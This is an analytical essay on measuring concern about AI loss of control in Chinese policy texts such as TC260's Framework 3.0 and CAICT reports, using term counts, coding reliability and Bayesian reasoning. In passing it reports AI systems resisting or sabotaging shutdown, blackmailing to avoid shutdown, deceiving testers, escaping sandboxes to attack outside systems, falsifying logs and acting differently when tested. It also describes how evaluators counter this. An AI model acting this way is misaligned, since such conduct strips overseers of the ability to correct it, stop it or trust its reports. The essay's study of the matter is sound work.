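A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when a category is rare, as AI escaping control is in most Chinese policy texts. If two coders each labeled only 5% of passages "escape", they would agree about 90% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.

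The summary of *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, is marked as awaiting review by a second editor.

Coders also need a definition of loss of control, and a United Nations scientific panel offered a usable one in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the term means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The law professor Li Qiang's definition in the CISS glossary is much broader. It probably covers an entry in Framework 3.0 about agents that misunderstand what someone wants or stray from their path (意图理解偏差、路径偏离), which the panel's definition probably excludes if someone can reliably stop the agent. Two coders who both used Li's definition could therefore agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still produce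 a total that is far too high under the panel's definition.

### Four texts from one week

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, and Chinese news sites covered it over the next few days. The table below gives hand counts of the main terms in four texts:

- TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the preface to the middle of page 8 of the Chinese text
- a three-paragraph notice on Xinhua's website, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)
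- the same notice on a Beijing news portal, 千龙网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)
- a longer report on the website of China National Radio, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)

The counts leave out the framework's table of contents and the menus on the web pages.

| Term | TC260, to p. 8 | 新华网 | 千龙网 | 央广网 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (失控) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape from human control (脱离人类控制) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
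| Always under human control (始终处于人类控制之下) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controllable (可控) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk (灾难性风险) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large model (大模型) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Superintelligence (超级智能 or 超级人工智能) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier (前沿) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four texts were not chosen at random and are far too few to represent Chinese policy, but the sample is small enough to check every hit. The count also stops before Framework 3.0's section on derivative risks, which begins on page 12. Framework 2.0 covered AI escaping human control in its section on derivative risks, so the full text of Framework 3.0 probably discusses escape more than these figures suggest.

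The seven hits for kekong include four copies of one phrase. TC260 wrote in its preface that it was following the principle of ensuring AI is safe and controllable (确保安全可控). The notice repeats this almost word for word, and the page on 千龙网 prints the notice twice. In an automated count of news articles, these copies would make interest in controllable AI appear to be growing.

The word shikong does not appear in the news texts, although one of the framework's five principles is about preventing it. Anyone studying only these texts would conclude that Framework 3.0 has little to do with loss of control. The 央广网 report does mention managing risks, but it uses everyday words, saying that officials want to be able to see risks and keep them in check (看得见、管得住).

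### One passage out of seven

All three hits for shikong in the framework are in its main text. The first is in the title of the principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control", and the second is in the sentence below it, about agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控). Both are relevant to AI escaping control. The third is mostly about breakdowns. It concerns the failure of a single machine in a group of robots or vehicles (单体失控), for example in an automated warehouse, which could spread to the others. Precision is therefore about two-thirds.

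Recall is much worse. On a fairly generous reading, the same pages have seven passages about AI that slips out of human control:

- a sentence in the preface about AI that recursively improves itself, and may develop beyond what people can foresee and control (超出人类的预判和掌控)
- the principle on preventing loss of control
- the introduction to the list of risks, which mentions escape from human control
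- an entry on models that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers or refuse instructions
- a box with examples of this, including models that disabled a shutdown script
- an entry on agents that start cyberattacks by themselves while pursuing a legitimate task
- a box with examples of that

Shikong appears in only one of these seven, so recall is about 14%. A stricter coder might merge each box with its entry, which would raise recall to 20%. Both figures are far below the 60% in the invented example.

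Adding "escape from human control" to the search should find one more passage, but a simple search of the extracted text misses it because the phrase is split across two lines in the PDF.

Qipian (欺骗, "deceive") is also used inconsistently. It appears twice in these pages, once for a model that deceives its testers and once for someone who fools a robot's sensors with false signals. Only the first use concerns the model's honesty.

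The zeros in the table are harder to interpret. TC260 may have avoided "frontier" and "superintelligence" on purpose, or its drafters may not have needed the words to describe dangerous abilities. For example, the box on cyberattacks describes "advanced models" (先进模型) that broke out of test environments. Many English-speaking researchers would call these frontier models.

### Consistency within TC260

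TC260 uses its set phrases consistently but uses the words within them in different senses. Within eight pages, shikong describes both agents that misbehave and a faulty machine in a group. In Framework 2.0 it also covered terrorists' access to weapons knowledge. The new version uses kekong three times, once about AI in general, once about a regulatory "sandbox" in which companies can experiment while the risks stay manageable (风险可控), and once about whether people can still operate a model that resists them (操作可控性).

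None of the three means freedom from foreign suppliers, which is slightly surprising because the same pages list foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety.

The Chinese table of contents uses yansheng (衍生) for both a category of risks and the measures against them, but the official English version uses "secondary" for the risks and "derivative" for the measures. An English reader could reasonably look for a fourth category of risks.

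### Consistency between issuers

Government bodies agree most closely where they repeat each other. In its principle on loss of control, TC260 lists laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, followed by preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Xi had listed the same items together in a speech in Shanghai two months earlier. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying on 15 September, the day after the framework's release, that AI's rapid development made it "all the more important" to promptly strengthen safeguards against it "getting out of control". This is close to another line in Xi's speech, so the statements by Xi, TC260 and the ministry shouldn't be counted as three independent judgments.

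Official Chinese sources are less consistent in their terms for newer ideas. TC260 writes about agents' "behaviour" getting out of control. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that warned of "operational loss of control", according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The two phrases may mean the same thing, but "operational" could also suggest a service that has stopped working properly. China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety, which may clarify this.

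The clearest difference is between officials and academics. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University used chaoji zhineng in the title of a report on risk and ethics in "the age of superintelligence" (超级智能时代). They published it in July, two months before Trump gave the word another meaning, so they can't have been following Washington. TC260 worked on similar questions that summer but doesn't use the word in its preface or principles, where such a phrase would normally appear.

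### Consistency over time

The word for AI has become much more common in Chinese plans, and shikong (loss of control) has become more prominent in the safety frameworks. But the frameworks haven't kept to one meaning of shikong. Framework 2.0 tied its principle on loss of control to threats to humanity's survival. Framework 3.0 keeps the principle's title, but the text below it gives agents' behaviour as the example and doesn't mention survival.

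Humanity's survival and development (人类生存发展) appears instead in the first principle of 3.0, at the end of a list of what AI could harm, after individuals' rights, the public interest and national security. The phrase now applies to any risk from AI, not only loss of control. A search for shikong (loss of control) would find the principle with that term in its title in both versions, but would not show this change.

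## When does a term show concern with catastrophic risk?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged in June 2025 that China had begun to talk "more concretely" about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Concreteness is a good thing to look for, but single words are a poor guide to it. TC260 has used shikong for a broken warehouse robot, and has described models that disabled a shutdown script without using it. Five questions about the whole passage work better:

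- What escapes control, and whose control does it escape? It could be an AI system, but also a rumour or a company's data.
- How would that happen? Copying itself, breaking out of a test environment and deceiving testers are all mechanisms, while "new challenges" is not.
- How bad could it get? The clearest passages mention mass death or the survival of humanity.
- Would the proposed remedy work against that danger? A filter for banned words would not stop a model from copying itself.
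- What priority does the danger get, and does anyone have to do something about it?

The number of questions a text answers doesn't show whether it is about catastrophic risk. A report on a driverless van that hit a car could answer the questions about what escaped and how, yet have nothing to do with catastrophe. A slogan about human survival is about catastrophe but could answer only the question about severity. Remedies and duties are less likely to be included by accident, because someone has to carry them out, but they show how seriously an issuer takes a danger rather than which danger it means.

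The formula about keeping AI under human control is, on its own, weak evidence of concern with catastrophic risk. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, used a version of it at the UN Security Council in September 2025. According to Concordia AI, he then urged major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Such weapons could kill a great many people, but Ma's remedy was restraint by governments, which would do little to stop an AI that attacked without any government's order.

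### "Extreme" loss of control

On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of cybersecurity coordination at the Cyberspace Administration, listed five AI challenges at a press conference. One was that leaps in models' abilities were overturning traditional ideas of security, and that an "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险, jiduan shikong fengxian) was emerging. The Chinese account is in 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

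Wang was unusually clear about what was escaping and how, saying that several technology giants had disclosed incidents during safety evaluations in which agents got round their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attacked real systems outside. Wang's account is a better description of a mechanism than Framework 2.0's sentence about a self-aware AI, partly because it describes events that had already happened. Wang also called the systems "frontier models" (前沿模型), so the regulator was by then using the narrower sense of qianyan at a domestic briefing.

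It is less clear how severe an "extreme" risk is. The word puts the risk at the top of a scale without specifying the scale, and the incidents Wang mentioned were computer break-ins. According to Concordia AI, a 2025 article in *Science* by Chinese legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek uses "extreme risks" for a different danger, the misuse of open-source models.

Wang's remarks on this risk end with a call for high vigilance (需要高度警惕), which is a weak remedy. The regulator also risked little by giving the warning, since the best-known such incident that summer, the attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's agents. Another of Wang's five challenges was "technological hegemony", which Wang said included some countries' use of false test reports to smear others' models. The regulator may be more willing to discuss escapes from American laboratories than foreign tests of Chinese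 models.

Global Times' English report, *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, gives a weaker version. It mentions the sandboxes but refers only to "the risk of advanced AI models losing control", and leaves out "extreme" and the call for vigilance.

Later that month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own list of six AI risks. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises them as threats to political security, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, technological monopolies, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. The list does not include AI escaping human control. Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber and wrote that cyber conflict was entering a stage of AI against AI, but he treated such models as tools that somebody uses against China.

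Chen nevertheless proposed monitoring and early warning, the same general remedies Xi had proposed for keeping AI under human control. His omission is weak evidence about the rest of the government, since a minister responsible for catching spies is likely to write about leaks.

### CAICT's "medium-low" priority

CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, gives the clearest statement of priorities. In a 58-page report of 24 November 2025, it acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it a medium-to-low priority. CAICT sets priorities by combining the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. The ranking below follows the account in AI Safety in China.

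| Priority | What belongs there | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already visible in current systems | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium-low | AGI-related self-awareness and loss of control | Very severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or with limited effects | Little threat so far |

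CAICT names what would escape and calls the harm very severe, but it says less about how the escape would happen. It divides model-level frontier risks into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness, and its example of self-awareness is AI agents conversing in a non-human language. Two programs could do that because it is efficient, without being aware of anything or escaping human control. In response to these risks, CAICT proposes long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

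The low ranking is partly a product of the method. An immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon, so a danger from future systems is marked down twice, once for immaturity and once for low likelihood. The top level also appears to be for risks that have already appeared. That is sensible for data leaks, because a ministry can learn from the early ones, but it would be a bad rule for an irreversible disaster.

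Multiplying severity by likelihood could produce a very different ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that loss of control had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people over the next decade. The expected toll would be a million deaths, which is far more harm than most data leaks cause. Nobody knows the real probability, and a later CAICT report acknowledges that the probability of incidents such as AI's use in biological and chemical weapons is hard to calculate. But CAICT's own ranking also depends on a judgment of likelihood.

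The ranking is still decent evidence of concern. An institute that thought runaway AI was nonsense could have left it out or put it at the bottom. CAICT's specialists apparently believed the danger was real but less urgent than some other problems. The incidents Wang Lihong described nine months later should have raised both the likelihood and the maturity under their criteria, so the ranking may no longer represent their view.

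CAICT's practical work matched its priorities. Its November report included tests of 15 open-source coding models, of which it rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. ChinAI adds that nine of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, and that CAICT published most of the results without names. (One model got the grade "controllable risk", which seems to be even better than "low risk". That is yet another use of "controllable".)

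CAICT's long safety report of November 2025 doesn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. *AI Safety in China* calls this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. An institution's safety report can evidently omit a risk that its head considers important.

### Better mechanisms in January

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a separate report on AI safety governance published in January, is much more specific about mechanisms. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown in up to 84% of runs. It also cites research on models that behave more safely when they detect that they are being tested.

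Some of the remedies fit these mechanisms well. CAICT describes testers who mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use, so that it can't adjust its behaviour to the situation. Others disguise tests as routine work, or monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. These methods would do little about banned content or a shortage of chips.

CAICT's January report gives a good technical account of how control could fail, but does not give it much prominence. The passage comes after hallucinations and errors in combining text with images, under a heading about models that become harder to control as they improve. It mentions the "huge potential risks" of superintelligence (巨大的潜在风险) but not human survival. The report's introduction puts more weight on ordinary problems that hold the industry back, including biased algorithms, data leaks and emotional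 dependence on chatbots. It also describes, apparently with approval, a worldwide shift from "macro" risks (宏观风险) towards the safety problems of industry.

Its wording may also have some official backing. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, its four authors have ties to CAICT, China's AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. These ties make the report harder to dismiss as the private interest of a few researchers, though they don't make it government policy.

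### An emergency plan without runaway AI

TC260's guidelines for emergencies in generative AI services (生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南) look more routine. According to Concordia AI, they make no reference to loss of control. They became public on 22 September 2025, but China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) gives their issue date as 15 September, the same day the committee issued Framework 2.0, which addresses threats to humanity's survival.

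The difference probably has more to do with the type of document than with disagreement within the committee. A framework can list anything that might go wrong, while an emergency plan has to describe incidents that a company's staff would recognise in their ordinary work.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guidelines cover ten categories of incident, which Concordia AI groups into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. TC260 grades incidents on four levels, by the importance of the service or data, the business losses and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the most serious level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be one level lower. The guidelines come closest to frontier risks in a brief mention of AI that shares hacking techniques.

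Trivium China's headline, *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), presents the standard as censorship policy, whereas Concordia AI thinks its procedures could eventually support responses to catastrophic risks. Trivium's label fits the example at the top of the scale. Concordia's view is more speculative but also reasonable, because response teams, drills and a channel for reporting serious incidents to regulators would be useful in almost any emergency.

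The containment measures, which include suspending a service and retraining a model, would be less useful because they would not reach copies on somebody else's servers, and neither would the one-click control in Framework 2.0. If an agent had escaped from a laboratory before release, there might also be no service to suspend.

### The missing "long-term risks"

The omission of long-term risks from a draft national standard is more suggestive. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that an initial draft of TC260's technical document on generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. TC260 then began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, but the first draft of that standard, from May 2024, did not refer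 to these risks. CSET's introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) describes the draft's main purpose as preventing content that the Party finds objectionable.

A few months later, in September 2024, TC260 published Framework 1.0, which covered AI escaping human control and AI that helps people make weapons. That doesn't fit well with the idea that TC260 had stopped worrying about such risks, or that companies had complained. The committee may have moved the subject to a document that didn't need a test for it. Assessors can sample a chatbot's answers and count the bad ones, but in 2024 they had no agreed way to check a service for long-term deception.

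TC260 still seems to be interested in the subject after the move. Framework 1.0 describes the dangers in more detail than a passing reference to long-term risks could. But it is voluntary, and a danger included in a national standard would have been more likely to become something that companies must test for.

### Limits on agents

TC260's 90-page 2026 report on AI agents has the opposite combination of mild language and fairly strong remedies. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the report identifies 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. Most are ordinary operational problems, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another.

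But the countermeasures include "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" and "system intervention mechanisms", which the newsletter takes as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. That is possible, since these measures would suit a serious escape. However, a company would also want them for an agent that made ordinary mistakes, such as ordering too many office supplies, so they don't prove that TC260 had a serious escape in mind.

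The same newsletter summarises a study by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, in which agents that thought they might be shut down falsified logs and hid errors. A team at Fudan University found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misbehaviour as legitimate work. An intervention mechanism that relied on an agent's own logs could therefore fail when people most needed it. If TC260's future standards prevent agents from altering their logs or disabling the off switch, that will be better evidence of concern about control than another mention of shikong.

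TC260 proposed eight standards for agents and prioritized six of them for the next one or two years, probably starting with a general security framework. These plans could produce requirements. Wang Lihong's call for vigilance used far more alarming language but produced none.

### What a stock phrase is worth

CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) opens by repeating Xi's call to make AI more safe, reliable, controllable and fair (安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性). Such phrases are weak evidence of worry about catastrophe because issuers who aren't worried use them too. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how weak:

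P(worried | phrase) = P(phrase | worried) × P(worried) / [P(phrase | worried) × P(worried) + P(phrase | unworried) × P(unworried)]

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that there is a 30% chance that an issuer is worried about catastrophic risk. If 80% of worried issuers and 60% of unworried ones use a stock phrase such as "safe and controllable", finding it gives:

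(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

The reader has learned very little. Now suppose the phrase is much more specific, say a warning that AI could copy itself and threaten humanity's survival, and that 40% of worried issuers and 5% of unworried ones use it:

(0.40 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 77%

Worried issuers use the specific phrase only half as often as the stock one, but it is much better evidence of concern because unworried issuers hardly ever use it. Worried issuers use the specific phrase 8 times as often as unworried issuers do, compared with about 1.3 times as often for the stock phrase.

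Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. A reader who found the stock phrase in ten documents from one ministry and treated each as independent evidence would raise the probability to about 88%. But if nine of the documents had copied the phrase from the tenth, the probability should stay at 36%.

The real rates are unknown and depend on the kind of text. A warning about runaway AI would be stronger evidence of concern about catastrophic risk in a plan for the steel industry than in a list of AI hazards.

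### Catastrophe read into routine wording

Some routine Chinese phrases sound more dramatic in English. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a basic law on AI. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the draft's high-risk activities include some that may trigger "systemic risk". The abilities it lists are large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making, deep synthesis (which covers deepfakes), social mobilisation and spread across borders, most of which a popular video app might have. A reader could easily mistake the draft for a frontier safety law because European law uses "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

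Translation can also obscure whether a test concerns control. CAICT's 2024 safety benchmark, the predecessor of Benchmark 2.0, had an item that ChinAI translates as "Appeal for power" and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for "power" and "rights" are both written quanli in pinyin. A model's request for power sounds more like a threat than a request for rights, which might only be repeating a plot from fiction.

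### Concern that public texts don't show

The absence of alarming words also doesn't show that an issuer is unconcerned. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 warns of growing risks from combining AI with chemicals that have civilian and military uses, but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention dangers from AI. Because Chinese government bodies had discussed the biological and nuclear dangers elsewhere, AI Safety in China suggests that the government may have emphasized chemicals to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted.

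Rules can also impose useful duties without mentioning catastrophe. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final rules on AI ethics reviews. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review projects before they start, and certain high-risk projects need another round of review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final rules dropped that exception. A committee could stop a dangerous experiment on "ethics" grounds, but it could also spend all its time on privacy.

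Some information never becomes public. According to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, quoted in ChinAI, China's regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". If a laboratory privately told officials that a model had tried to escape, outsiders could see a new rule months later without knowing why it was introduced. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) also criticises China's standards-setting body for becoming less transparent and often delaying publication.

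In the invented example, the absence of the specific phrase lowers the probability of worry from 30% to about 21%. If half of the worried issuers who would have used the phrase kept it out of public texts, its absence would lower the probability only to about 27%. A reader could then learn almost nothing from the absence. It still wouldn't be evidence of hidden worry, because unworried issuers would omit the phrase more often than worried ones.

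Comparing what an institution writes for different audiences can show some of what a single text leaves out. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the World Internet Conference's expert report of November 2025, warned of risks to human survival and lists two CAICT employees, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, among its contributors. CAICT published its own report, with the medium-low ranking, the same month. The two employees may only have commented on a draft, and an institute's staff needn't agree. But anyone who read only CAICT's own report would not know that some of its people had also worked on plans to suspend dangerous AI experiments in an emergency.
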